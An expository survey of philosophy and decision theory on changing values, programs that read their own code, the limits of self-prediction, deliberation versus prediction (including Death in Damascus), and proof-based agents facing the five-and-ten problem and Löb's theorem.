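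If only present values count, Aneri should choose conservation. But this view seems to give absurd advice when tastes change. It seems to tell Erik, who loves rollercoasters, to buy a cheap ticket for a theme park visit at ninety, when he will no longer enjoy them. A defender can reply that Erik now values enjoyment at the time of the visit, so even by his present values he shouldn't buy the ticket. Pettigrew accepts this reply for pleasures but not for Aneri's choice, since she has no equally obvious single aim that both jobs serve. He also wants it to be rational, at least sometimes, for people to escape their current values.

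Another view is that Aneri should judge each life by the values she would have while living it, in which case she should join the police, since 7 is more than 6. Pettigrew objects that this makes it too easy to abandon one's values, because any conversion, however radical, would be worthwhile if it left the convert more satisfied. The view also gives the wrong answer for Chinara, who longs to have written a novel but will stop caring about it once it is finished. She will never have what she wants at the time she wants it, yet it can't be irrational for her to write the novel. A defender can reply that each self should rate the whole of her life, not just its own moment, so the selves who are writing count in the novel's favor. Pettigrew does not object to this version, which amounts to giving every self equal weight.

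Asking which choice the later self would approve of may not help. Aneri would approve of either choice after making it, so there are two fixed points. Cheragh, another would-be novelist, has no fixed point. Writing her book would raise her literary standards so far that she would regret having written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and regret not writing it.

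Pettigrew's own proposal is to take a weighted average of the values of an agent's different selves. If Aneri's present self has weight w and her later self 1 − w, police work is worth 3w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 4w. Conservation is worth 6 to both selves, so she should join the police only if w is below 1/4. One objection is that her present preferences already reflect how much she cares about her later values, so there is nothing left to average. Pettigrew replies by distinguishing her local values, such as how much she now prizes conformity, from the values she should use to make decisions, and says he is asking how the second should depend on the first. This answers the objection but doesn't settle what w should be. The average also makes sense only if the different selves' values are measured on the same scale.

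In Spohn's *Strategic Rationality*, a person judges whether each change in values would lead to a superior standpoint, an inferior one or one that is neither. Education usually leads to a superior standpoint and brainwashing to an inferior one, while the changes that come with age may lead to neither. The later self will do whatever it then prefers, as in sophisticated choice. But the present self evaluates the result from the standpoint it would reach if it went through only the favorable changes, rather than weighing all the selves against one another.

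Spohn considers how to get to a dinner party with good wine. Taking a cab both ways is worth −40. If he drives there, he will be drunk when he leaves and will value driving home at −5 and a cab home at −30, so he will drive. Sober, he values driving home at −50. Drunkenness is an inferior standpoint, so he uses his sober value for the drive home, compares −40 with −50, and takes a cab to the party. Driving there and taking a cab back would be worth −30, but he can't count on his drunk self to do it. If the evening were going to educate him instead of making him drunk, he would rely on his later evaluation.

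The distinction also matters for Armstrong's second condition, which resembles the reflection principle Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. That principle requires people who know what they will believe later to believe it now. Spohn accepts this only for favorable changes, since someone who expects to get drunk and think driving is safe shouldn't think so in advance. By the same reasoning, an agent that expects someone to tamper with its values shouldn't adopt the new ones early.

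One objection is that the present self decides which standpoints are superior, so a bigot could dismiss every more tolerant standpoint as inferior. Pettigrew similarly objects to relying on preferences about which preferences to have, because these can change too and he sees no reason why they should take priority over ordinary preferences. Spohn replies to the first objection that the theory aims only to work out what follows from the rankings people already make, and leaves open whether those rankings are right.

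Spohn's rule leaves the person choosing to judge whether one standpoint is superior, which is the hard part. One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. If he regards this change as a decline, then under Spohn's rule he should sign. If he thinks neither standpoint is superior, he should judge the outcome as his retired self will, and not sign.

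## How a program can use its own code, and what it cannot predict

Hibbard's self-modelling agent learns about itself from a record of its past behavior. A computer program can use something more direct, its own source code, which is the text of the instructions it follows. This may look impossible, because a program that contained its complete source code would contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. But a program can build the copy while it runs, as this one does in the language Python:

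```
data = 'print("data = " + repr(data)); print(data)'
print("data = " + repr(data)); print(data)
```

The first line stores text under the name "data", and the second line prints that text twice. The second line first prints "data = " followed by the text in quotation marks, which the function repr adds, and this reproduces the first line. It then prints the text without quotation marks, which reproduces the second line. The stored text is a copy of only the second line, so it doesn't have to contain itself.

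A program can also keep the result instead of printing it, and then analyse it or pass it to another program. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version of this, now called the second recursion theorem. Let Q be any program that takes two inputs, a piece of code and some data y. Then there is a program p such that, for every y,

p(y) = Q(p, y).

The program p does whatever Q would do with p's code. A programmer can therefore write "source = my own source code" in any program and know that some real program behaves as written.

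The proof is short. For any program x that takes two inputs, let s(x) be the code of a program that takes one input y and runs x on the pair (x, y). Writing s(x) is only text editing and doesn't involve running x. Let e be the program that computes Q(s(x), y) when given x and y, and let p be s(e). Then

p(y) = e(e, y) = Q(s(e), y) = Q(p, y).

The Python program has the same structure, a text together with a quoted copy of that text.

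### Having the code, reasoning about it and running it

Suppose Ruth leaves her tax return to a program that can read its own source code. The program can measure the code's length without learning anything about what the code will do. It can also reason about the code. If every path through the instructions ends with "file", the program can conclude, without running the code, that it will file if it finishes. This reasoning doesn't always succeed. Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no program can determine, for every piece of code, whether the code's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

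The program can instead run its own code and use the result as its forecast, but then it never finishes because, like the first version of Ruth's program, it has no base case. Kleene's theorem doesn't guarantee that the program finishes, because both sides of the theorem's equation can be undefined. If Q runs the code it receives and returns the opposite answer, the theorem still supplies a program p that does what Q does when given p's code. This p never answers, because any answer it gave would have to be the opposite of itself.

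### The contrary program

Let predict be any program that takes a piece of code and returns "file" or "leave it" as a forecast of what the code will do. The following program uses predict on itself:

```
contrary():
    source = my own source code
    if predict(source) is "file":
        return "leave it"
    otherwise:
        return "file"
```

Suppose that predict always halts, meaning that it finishes and gives an answer. Suppose also that it is right about every program that returns an action, and that the contrary program can read the forecast before it acts. The contrary program then receives a forecast and returns the opposite action. Since it returned an action, the forecast should have been right, but it was wrong. The three assumptions therefore can't all be true. Which one fails depends on how predict works.

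| What predict does | What happens | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the code until it finishes | Each program waits for the other forever | predict always halts |
| Gives up after a while and answers "leave it" | The contrary program files | predict is always right |
| Takes longer than the contrary program has | The contrary program does whatever it does by default, and the forecast can be right | The forecast can be read in time |

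With unlimited time, the contrary program can run any predictor to the end, so no program can both always halt and always be right. (A predictor that may answer at random has another way out.)

Alan Turing had used the same kind of argument for the halting problem, which asks for a program that can tell whether any given program will ever finish. If such a tester existed, one could write a program that runs the tester on its own code, then stops if the answer is "runs forever" and runs forever if the answer is "stops".

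Predicting a program's answer and testing whether it halts are equivalent problems if the predictor must also report when a program will never answer. Someone with a halting tester could predict any program by checking whether it finishes and, if it does, running it. Someone with such a predictor could find out whether a program X finishes by asking about a new program that runs X and then files. The predictor would answer "file" exactly when X finishes. General prediction is impossible because there is no general way to know how long to wait for a program to finish. If a program is certain to finish, anyone can find out what it does by running it.

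*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) applies these results to any decision maker whose reasoning a computer could simulate in principle, including one that uses chance or quantum mechanics. The results rule out a single method for predicting every decision, but particular decisions can still be easy to predict. For example, Lloyd used to study a restaurant's menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as Lloyd's wife knew in advance.

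If predict halts, an outside program can still predict the contrary program by running predict on it and reversing the answer. Someone could then write a new contrary program that does the opposite of what the outside program predicts, but the outside program would still be right about the original one.

### How long self-prediction takes

Turing's argument is about programs with unlimited time, which real decision makers don't have. Lloyd therefore considers programs with a time limit and counts a failure to answer in time as "no". One can always predict such a program's answer by running it until its time is up, but no general method can always predict the answer faster than the program itself produces it.

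Suppose that every program is allowed 1,000 steps and that some predictor never needs more than 900. A contrary program could spend 50 steps assembling its own code, run the predictor on it for up to 900, and use the remaining 50 to do the opposite of what was predicted, which would make the predictor wrong. So a predictor that is always right must sometimes take more than 900 steps. A predictor that runs the contrary program for 1,000 steps correctly answers "no", because the contrary program runs out of time before it gets the forecast.

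Lloyd's proof adapts a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, and lets the time limit grow with the length of the program and the question. Lloyd numbers the time-limited programs and the questions, then puts them in a table with a row for each program and a column for each question. Suppose a predictor could fill in any entry within the time limit. Then a program g that answers each question k with the opposite of program k's answer could also meet the limit, so g would have its own row. On the question with the same number as that row, g would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible, so no such predictor exists. Lloyd shows that the same result holds for a program that answers questions about its own decisions.

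The proof shows only that a general method for predicting decisions is slow for some of them, and Lloyd's choices of lunch were not among these. Because this result concerns the worst case, it doesn't establish Lloyd's claim that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must, on average, do at least as much computation as we do.

The proof also does not show that a predictor must think in the same way as the agent. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine a computer in a locked safe that works out a cook's breakfast from a scan of the cook's brain and apartment the night before. In the morning the cook remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with maple syrup. Krumm and Müller think it matters to the cook's freedom whether the computer had to reproduce that memory to get the answer, but argue that it makes no difference whether the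 computer finishes before or after breakfast. They conjecture that any machine able to reproduce the output of every program must imitate most programs step by step. The standard textbook designs do so, but Krumm and Müller could not settle whether every possible design must.

### Keeping the prediction private

Philosophers have debated the limits of self-prediction since 1950, when Karl Popper argued that no calculator can predict all of its own future, even if the laws of physics are deterministic. According to Takács in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper thought that once a system learns about its predictor, its behavior depends on the predictor's behavior, so the predictor has to predict itself.

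Popper also used Kurt Gödel's work on questions that a formal system can't answer about itself. He argued that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer such a question about its own information. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that an engineer could build the computer to respond to every mathematical question with an error message, and that this response would be easy to predict.

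The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that people's choices are open in one sense even if their brains are as mechanical as clockwork. *A critical analysis of Donald M. MacKay's contribution to theology and science* (Coghill, 2023) describes his thought experiment. An observer with an instrument that shows every detail of Ruth's brain predicts that she will file. But if Ruth came to believe the observer's description of her brain, it would change her brain and so be out of date. MacKay concluded that Ruth isn't bound to accept the prediction until she has made up her mind, although the observer is right to rely on it. Coghill finds a mistake about necessity and possibility in this argument, but thinks restating it in terms of possible worlds can repair it.

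Takács uses MacKay's idea to argue that no physical agent can predict its own decisions, because learning each prediction changes the agent's brain, so it always needs a new prediction. But the change in the brain shows only that the old prediction may be wrong. Ruth's brain changes when she learns the prediction that she will file, but she may still file, and then the prediction is a fixed point.

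A yes-or-no action can depend on a revealed yes-or-no prediction in only four ways: it can always be yes, always be no, match the prediction, or reverse it. Only reversal leaves no correct prediction. Rummens and Cuypers, however, think that predictions that stay correct after being revealed are exceptional.

If an agent does reverse predictions, the usual reply is that an observer can still predict it correctly by keeping the prediction secret. Rummens and Cuypers imagine a contrary voter who must choose 0 or 1 in a referendum, and a predictor that must print its forecast beforehand. If the voter sees the forecast, the forecast will be wrong, however powerful the predictor is. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the voter will choose 1, but if the predictor printed 1, the voter would choose 0. Rummens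 (2022) explains in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that the predictor can hold the correct forecast in its memory but can't reveal it without making it false.

In *The Open Universe*, Ismael gives a version with one computer. If the computer is asked whether the answer it is about to display is "no", it can't answer truthfully. Any other computer could, and so could the same computer at any other time.

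Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help if the agent can work it out for itself. Michael Scriven described such an agent in 1965, with the same information and abilities as its predictor. The contrary program is another example, because it runs `predict` itself. According to Takács, Victor Gijsbers concludes that even an observer outside the universe would fail if the agent could carry out the observer's method, and that the paradox always comes from the halting problem. Rummens replies that some cases contain nothing undecidable. The contrary voter seems to be one, since the voter only reads the forecast on a piece of paper and does the opposite.

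An observer predicting an agent must therefore keep the forecast secret, and the agent must also lack the time, information or method to compute it before acting. An agent predicting its own present decision can't hide the forecast from itself, because whatever it has worked out is already available to it.

### A computer that simulates itself

Kleene's theorem also shows that a computer can simulate the whole of its world, including itself, provided that it doesn't need the result in time. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves this in a paper last revised in January 2026. The world in Wolpert's proof consists of a computer and its surroundings. Let g(t, w, n) be the state of both after t steps if the surroundings start in state w and the computer starts with program n. Wolpert assumes that g is computable and that the computer can run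 any program on data it reads from its surroundings. For any chosen t, there is then a program n* that, for every w, eventually outputs

g(t, w, n*).

This is a complete description of the world at step t, including the computer that is producing the description.

One of Wolpert's examples shows how the computer can avoid having to simulate a computer simulating a computer, without end. Suppose the computer is to describe the world at step 100. It copies the initial state of its surroundings and then only counts until step 100. Its own state at that step is easy to describe, because its memory holds little more than the copy and the count. It then uses the copy to work out the state of its surroundings at step 100, and finishes at, say, step 250.

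Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating, because the computer simulates nothing until step 100 has passed. In another version, the computer runs continuously. Each time it finishes a description, it starts describing the world as it was when it finished, so it is always behind and describes only some moments.

Wolpert proves that the delay is unavoidable. If the computer had finished by step 100, its memory at that step would contain a complete description of the surroundings and of that same memory, and this description would be longer than the memory itself. Popper had argued that a predictor can't contain enough information about itself. He was right if that information is a complete description of the computer and its surroundings at the present moment, but Kleene had already proved that a program can contain enough information about its own code.

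A forecast of a single action is much shorter. If every path through a program's code ends with "file", the program can print "I will file" as its first step, long before it files. It can do this however long its memory is, and the forecast is correct as long as printing it doesn't change the action.

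## Predicting a choice while making it

On Monday evening Ruth can ask how likely she is to file on Tuesday, as she might about anyone else. Asking how likely she is to file tonight, while she is still deciding, is different because her decision will settle the answer. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that she then shouldn't assign any probability to filing. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. He allows her a probability for Tuesday's choice, which she isn't making yet. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes this view from the weaker claim that she can't be certain what she will choose.

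Suppose a refund this month has a probability of 0.8 if Ruth files tonight and 0.2 if she doesn't. If she gives the refund an overall probability of 0.5, her probability of filing must be (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5. So the ban on having a probability for filing would also prevent her from having one for the refund.

### Betting on one's own choice

Levi and Spohn start from a common way of measuring probabilities. If Ruth is equally willing to buy or sell, for 90, a bet that pays 200 if it rains, her probability of rain is 90/200, or 0.45. This ratio, her betting rate, should be the same for larger and smaller bets.

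Bets on Ruth's own choice don't work like this. In the original example, filing on Monday is worth 4.1 less to her than waiting. Suppose someone offers her a bet on filing tonight that costs 10 and pays 15, in the same units. The gain of 5 outweighs the 4.1, so she buys the bet and files. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the gain is only 2, and she declines. The ratio of price to payout is 2/3 in both bets. Spohn concludes that only the gain matters, so Ruth has no betting rate that could serve as her probability of filing.

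Rabinowicz replies that Ruth should buy the first bet only if she is confident that she will then file. Spohn seems to assume that she is certain of this because she knows she is rational. But someone who knows that she will do the rational thing, and can work out what it is, is already certain of her choice, which is inconsistent with even the weaker claim. If Ruth merely thinks it likely that she would file, the offer still raises her probability of filing, so it can't measure what that probability was before. Rabinowicz accepts this but concludes only that bets are the wrong way to measure the probability.

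Levi treats the choice and the bet as one decision with four options, since Ruth can file or wait, with or without the bet. She prefers to wait. If a bet on waiting pays 100, waiting with the bet is at least as good as waiting without it at any price up to 100. Her betting rate for waiting is therefore 1, and if this is her probability, she is certain that she will wait. Levi also holds that an option is not open to someone who is certain that she will not take it. Filing would then not be an option for Ruth, and the same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every choice. Principles of rational choice would have nothing left to rule out, so Levi instead gives up the idea that Ruth has probabilities for her own options while she is choosing.

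Rabinowicz objects that being willing to wait and bet doesn't make Ruth willing to bet. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he isn't certain to swerve. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that waiting and betting together is one of Ruth's options, so she can't doubt that she will do both if she chooses it. Someone who considers the bet by itself is no longer deliberating about the act.

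This reply keeps the calculation valid but makes the result less interesting. If the price Ruth would pay depends only on what she wants and what she controls, it doesn't reveal how likely she thinks she is to wait. Levi says the argument depends on equating probabilities with betting rates, and that giving probabilities to one's options isn't incoherent in itself. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, make a similar point about Frank Ramsey's theory from the 1920s, which defines degrees of belief by choices among gambles. In that theory, a gamble on one's own present choice is just a bonus for making it, so it can't define a degree of belief. But the theory is easy to extend, for instance by adding the forecasts of a digital assistant the agent carries.

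Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could reveal such a probability in principle. Ruth agrees to trade a bet that pays 100 if she files. The price is fixed, but she doesn't know whether she will have to buy or sell, so the agreement gives her no extra reason to file or to wait. Suppose she thinks that filing is 70 percent likely. At a price of 60 she might have to sell, and would then lose 10 on average. At 80 she might have to buy, and would again lose 10 on average. If she guards against the worse case, she will agree only to a price of 70. In practice she would usually have some idea which side she would be on, and this would give her an extra reason to file or to wait.

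### Whether the probabilities have any use

Spohn also argues, more simply, that people choose the option they like most, so the probability that they will choose it plays no role. White, in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to get out of bed. If the fact that they will probably stay in bed persuades them to get up, they are no longer likely to stay, and they lose their reason for getting up.

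The philosopher Jim Joyce rejects Levi's ban, but agrees that it is always a fallacy to argue that one should do something because one is likely to do it. In Joyce's account, which Liu and Price quote at length, the probabilities an agent assigns to her own choices help explain how deliberation produces an action. As Ruth comes to see filing as the better option, she becomes more confident that she will decide to file, and once she is certain, she has decided. Becoming more confident of something because it looks attractive is usually wishful thinking, but Ruth's belief that she will file is self-fulfilling, so her growing confidence is itself evidence that she will. Joyce therefore thinks that while deliberating she may ignore any earlier evidence about what she is likely to do.

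Liu and Price think this leaves Joyce and Levi with little to disagree about. Joyce says the agent has a belief that she will file, and Levi would call the same state part of an intention to file. Neither account requires her to infer it from her track record.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, opposes the ban on assigning probabilities to one's own choices while deliberating, partly because it creates gaps in a person's beliefs. At lunch Ruth may think it 50 percent likely that she will file tonight. Under the ban, she loses this probability when she begins to deliberate and regains one when she finishes, although beginning to deliberate gave her no evidence against it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are normal whenever updating takes time. An airport arrivals board shows no arrival time while its flaps are turning, and a detective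 thinking through a new clue may temporarily have no opinion about whether the butler is guilty.

Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers could have a probability for Ruth's choice when she, who has the best evidence, could not. Liu and Price reply that people asked whether they believe it is raining consider the weather, not their own minds. Similarly, if Ruth asks herself whether she will file, she normally answers by considering whether to file. This explains why a forecast from her past behavior doesn't settle the question for her. She can still have such a forecast, and Liu and Price accept that she could keep the lunchtime figure and call it a probability.

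Predicting a choice while making it might help. Rabinowicz suggests that people can save time by not thinking hard about an option that looks unattractive and that they are unlikely to choose.

### Forecasting instead of deciding

White describes a friend who has come into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees it would be better to save it. He is only predicting what he will do, and anyone who knows him would predict the same. White objects that the friend is speculating about something he should be deciding.

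White accepts some uses of self-prediction. Someone who tends to be cruel to their mother on the phone may do better to send her an email on Mother's Day. But Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets, can't justify revealing a friend's secret today to impress people by saying that he would have revealed it eventually. White's rule is that people may not use an expected failing to gain something they would have to forgo if they were better or stronger. These forecasts are about later choices. For the choice someone is making now, White accepts Spohn's argument that the probability of making it is irrelevant.

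In *Prediction and Decision*, a paper for the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi (2026) argues that someone can make a decision even while certain what it will be. Evidence bears on whether a person will do something, and reasons for acting bear on whether to do it, so answering one question doesn't answer the other. Suppose neuroscientists can make a person decide to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. Shortly before then, the person sees the dreary weather and decides to stay on the couch, still confident that the scientists will succeed. At 7:30 the person thinks a walk would be fine after all and goes, without ever having had to doubt the prediction.

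By Levi's standard, staying on the couch was never an option at 7:30. Hieronymi distinguishes being certain of an outcome from being unable to affect it. Someone with a 30 percent genetic risk of a terminal illness is uncertain of the outcome but may be unable to affect it. The walk is certain, but it happens only because the person decides to take it. This distinction is a good answer to the weaker claim, at least when people predict that they will do what they would want themselves to do. Hieronymi thinks that problems arise when the prediction differs from what they would want, and in some situations the two must differ because a confident forecast of either option is a reason to choose the other.

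### Death in Damascus

The best-known example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. In one version, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or travel to Aleppo. Death, whose predictions are always right, has already predicted where the man will be and will wait there. Survival is worth 10 to the man, dying is worth 0, and travelling lowers either value by 1.

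Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good things are likely to be given that the agent performs it. It recommends staying, because the man dies either way and staying saves him the cost of the journey. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about. The man can't change where Death is waiting, so he should weigh the two possible locations by their present probabilities, and use the same weights for both acts. Let p be his probability of staying. Since Death is always right, p is also his probability that Death is waiting in Damascus. Going would save him if Death is in Damascus, and staying would save him if Death is in Aleppo, so

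U(go) = 10p − 1 and U(stay) = 10(1 − p).

If he is certain that he will stay, going is worth 9 and staying is worth 0. If he is certain that he will go, staying is worth 10 and going is worth −1. Being certain of either choice therefore makes the other look better. If p is his probability of staying, the two choices are equally good when 10p − 1 = 10 − 10p, which gives p = 0.55, and each is then worth 4.5.

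Spohn's argument that such probabilities are useless works for the choice to get out of bed but fails here, as Rabinowicz points out. The man's probability of staying is evidence about where Death is, which matters to him and which he doesn't control. Levi says that if deliberation excludes prediction, then Newcomb's problem, a related puzzle about a predictor, isn't a proper decision problem. The same would apply to this problem, even though the man still has to decide whether to stay or go.

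Richard Jeffrey proposed that people should choose only ratifiable options, meaning options that would still look best if they assumed they had finally decided on them. An option is ratifiable if being certain of choosing it is a fixed point. In this version of Death in Damascus, neither option is ratifiable. If Death were right no more than 55 percent of the time, whichever city the man chose, staying would be ratifiable, because the small advantage of fleeing would not be worth the journey.

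### Deliberation as step-by-step adjustment

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, uses the example to illustrate Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberation. Skyrms lets p change as the man thinks. The man calculates the value of each option and raises the probability of the better one somewhat. He then revises his probability for Death's location to match and calculates the values again. A simple rule of this kind is

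new p = p + c·(U(stay) − U(go)) = p + c·(11 − 20p),

where c sets the size of the steps, and p stops at 0 or 1 if the formula would take it further. Until it reaches one of those limits, each round multiplies its distance from 0.55 by 1 − 20c. The table shows what happens if the man starts at 0.9.

| c | Next four values of p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.76, 0.68, 0.63, 0.60 | approaches 0.55 from above |
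| 0.05 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | arrives in one step |
| 0.08 | 0.34, 0.68, 0.47, 0.60 | overshoots by less each time |
| 0.10 | 0.20, 0.90, 0.20, 0.90 | alternates forever |
| 0.12 | 0.06, 1, 0, 1 | alternates between certainties |

If 0 < c < 0.1, the rule is a contraction and converges to 0.55 from any starting point. With larger steps, the man reacts so strongly to each forecast that he makes the opposite forecast true.

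With two options, an equilibrium exists whenever the options' values change continuously with p. If staying is at least as good as going when p = 1, staying is ratifiable. If going is at least as good as staying when p = 0, going is ratifiable. Otherwise, U(stay) − U(go) is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it is zero at some p in between, and that p is an equilibrium.

### What to do at 0.55

At 0.55 the man is indifferent, but he still has to spend tomorrow in one city or the other. If he becomes even slightly more inclined to stay or to go, the other option looks better.

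Frank Arntzenius holds that deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision, which here means the man is 55 percent confident that he will stay and 45 percent confident that he will go. On his view, rationality requires the man to reach this state, and either act may follow from it. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that for many problems of this kind the proposal relies on a miscalculation of expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's approach.

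Joyce holds that people should act on a comparison of their options only if it uses all the freely available evidence about what their acts would cause. Suppose the man starts at p = 0.3, where staying is worth 7 and going 2, and immediately decides to stay. He has ignored evidence, since his new inclination to stay makes it more likely that Death is in Damascus. At 0.55, further deliberation gives him no such evidence, so he may pick either city. Once he has picked one, the other will look better, but if he reconsiders he will only return to 0.55.

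These answers explain how the man can act without being irrational, but they don't improve his prospects. Each option is worth 4.5 by the causal calculation, but he is certain to die and has a 45 percent chance of paying for the journey as well, so his expected payoff is −0.45. Arif Ahmed based an objection to causal decision theory on this in 2014. Suppose a merchant offers, for a small fee, to tell the man the result of a coin toss that even Death can't predict. Letting the coin decide gives him an even chance of survival, which is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 before the fee. But whatever probability he gives to Death's location, at least one of staying and going is worth 4.5 or more by the causal calculation, so causal decision theory never tells him to pay.

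Deliberating until one reaches equilibrium isn't always wise. Schwarz supposes that Death is right only 60 percent of the time, but that Death's sister will kill the man at once if he ends up unsure what he will do. Without the sister, the payoffs above would put the equilibrium at p = 0.75. With her, he should firmly choose one city, although neither choice is ratifiable. If he firmly chooses to stay, he has a 40 percent chance of survival.

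Another objection is that the result can depend on where deliberation began. In the original problem, small steps lead to 0.55 from any starting point, but the man may have to act before he gets there. With c = 0.02, if he starts at 0.9, he remains above 0.55, so going looks better whenever he runs out of time. If he starts at 0.2, he remains below 0.55, so staying always looks better.

The starting point matters more if there are several equilibria. Suppose that, instead of Death, an infallible rescuer waits where he predicts the man will be, and the man survives only if they meet. Staying is then worth 10p and going 10(1 − p) − 1. Both options are ratifiable, and they are equally good at p = 0.45. If p starts above 0.45, the man becomes certain that he will stay, which is worth 10, and if it starts below, he becomes certain that he will go, which is worth 9.

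On Arntzenius's approach, neither man is irrational, because each ends in equilibrium, and people who begin with different beliefs often reach different decisions. A defender of Joyce's approach could add that a starting probability is acceptable if it reflects what the man knows about himself. But Joyce also allows people to ignore such evidence while deliberating. If the man may ignore it, he has no reason to start below 0.45, where deliberation will lead him to the worse result.

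## Choosing by proving what would follow from one's own choice

The man in Damascus could only assign probabilities to where he would be tomorrow. A program that can read its own code and its world's code could instead try to prove what would follow from each choice, and then pick the one with the best result:

```
agent():
    for each action a:
        search for a proof of "if agent() returns a, world() returns u"
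    return the action with the highest u
```

Here world() is a program that calls agent() and returns the agent's utility. Kleene's recursion theorem lets each program refer to its own code and to the other's. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic. Its axioms describe the whole numbers, and it can also describe what programs do at each step.

*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) uses Newcomb's problem to explain why the simpler method of substituting each action for the call to agent() and running the world isn't enough. One box holds $1,000. A second box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Suppose the predictor runs different code from the agent's but always gives the same answer. Substituting an action for the call to agent() doesn't change the prediction, so taking both boxes always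 looks $1,000 better. An agent that can prove the two programs equivalent can also prove that taking both boxes yields $1,000 and taking only the second yields $1,000,000.

The weakness of this method is that the logic its proofs use counts "if X, then Y" as true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. Suppose the agent takes one box. Then "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,000" and "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets nothing" are both true. The first follows from the world's code alone, but the second follows only from the fact that the agent won't take both, so it does no harm unless the agent can prove that fact before choosing.

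### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show how the agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten could become convinced that the ten would leave it with nothing. It cares only about the money and runs this program:

```
agent():
    search for a proof of
        "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y"
    if the search finds one with x greater than y:
        return 5
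    otherwise:
        return 10
```

The search has a time limit, so the program always finishes. If the limit is long enough, the program finds such a proof with x = 5 and y = 0 and takes the five, though one would expect it to find no such proof and take the ten.

This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a sufficiently strong formal system proves "if P is provable in the system, then P is true", then it proves P. The system can therefore prove that a proof of P would guarantee P's truth only if it can already prove P.

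The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself, much as Kleene's programs do. S is the sentence "If S is provable, then P."

1. Suppose S is provable. Then the system proves "if S is provable, then P", because that is S.
2. The system can check the proof of S, so it also proves that S is provable.
3. Together these give a proof of P. So if S is provable, P is provable.
4. By assumption, if P is provable, P is true. So if S is provable, then P.
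5. The last sentence is S itself, and the system can carry out all of this reasoning, so it has proved S.
6. It can therefore prove that S is provable, and by step 4 it proves P.

If P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, Löb's assumption amounts to "the system is consistent". A system that proves its own consistency therefore proves that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. According to *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, Gödel stated it at the end of his 1931 paper and outlined a proof.

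For the agent, let P be "If I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0."

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of P, or of another sentence with x greater than y, before its time runs out. Either way, it takes the five.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument uses only the code of the agent and the world, so the formal system can carry it out.
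6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

Each of these steps is correct, and P is true. But P is true only because the agent acts on the proof, just as a published forecast of a bank run may come true only because depositors act on it. Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, since it will only confirm the proof. A time limit doesn't necessarily help either. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

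### Changing the search

This agent treats its two options differently, taking the five if it finds a proof and the ten by default. Suppose it instead looks for any proof of what both actions yield, starting with the shortest, and takes the better action. It then takes the ten, since the correct proof is very short. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) points out that this depends on the world being simple. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which these programs attempt to formalise.) If the world runs a long computation before paying out the ten, the correct proof has to include the steps of that computation. The bad proof doesn't need those steps, so it stays about as short as before. If the computation ended by paying 0 instead of 10, the agent might choose correctly because of the bad proof.

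Slepnev also describes an agent that acts on any valid proof it receives. A malicious supplier can use Löb's theorem to produce a valid proof that taking the five is best, so checking proofs for errors isn't enough to protect the agent.

Another option is to stop comparing actions. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, notes that an agent avoids the problem if it takes any action that it can prove is good enough, such as one that yields at least $7. The agent then proves "if I take this action, I get at least $7" and takes that action, so the "if" part is true. The agent may settle for much less than it could get, and if no action provably meets its standard, it needs a time limit to stop searching. The problem also returns if the agent has a fallback action and departs from it only for something provably better. With the ten as its fallback, it can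 prove "if I take the ten, I get $1" and take the five, which makes that statement true only because the agent doesn't take the ten.

### Doing what one has proved one won't do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule to address this problem. Before comparing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. This rule is usually called "playing chicken with the universe".

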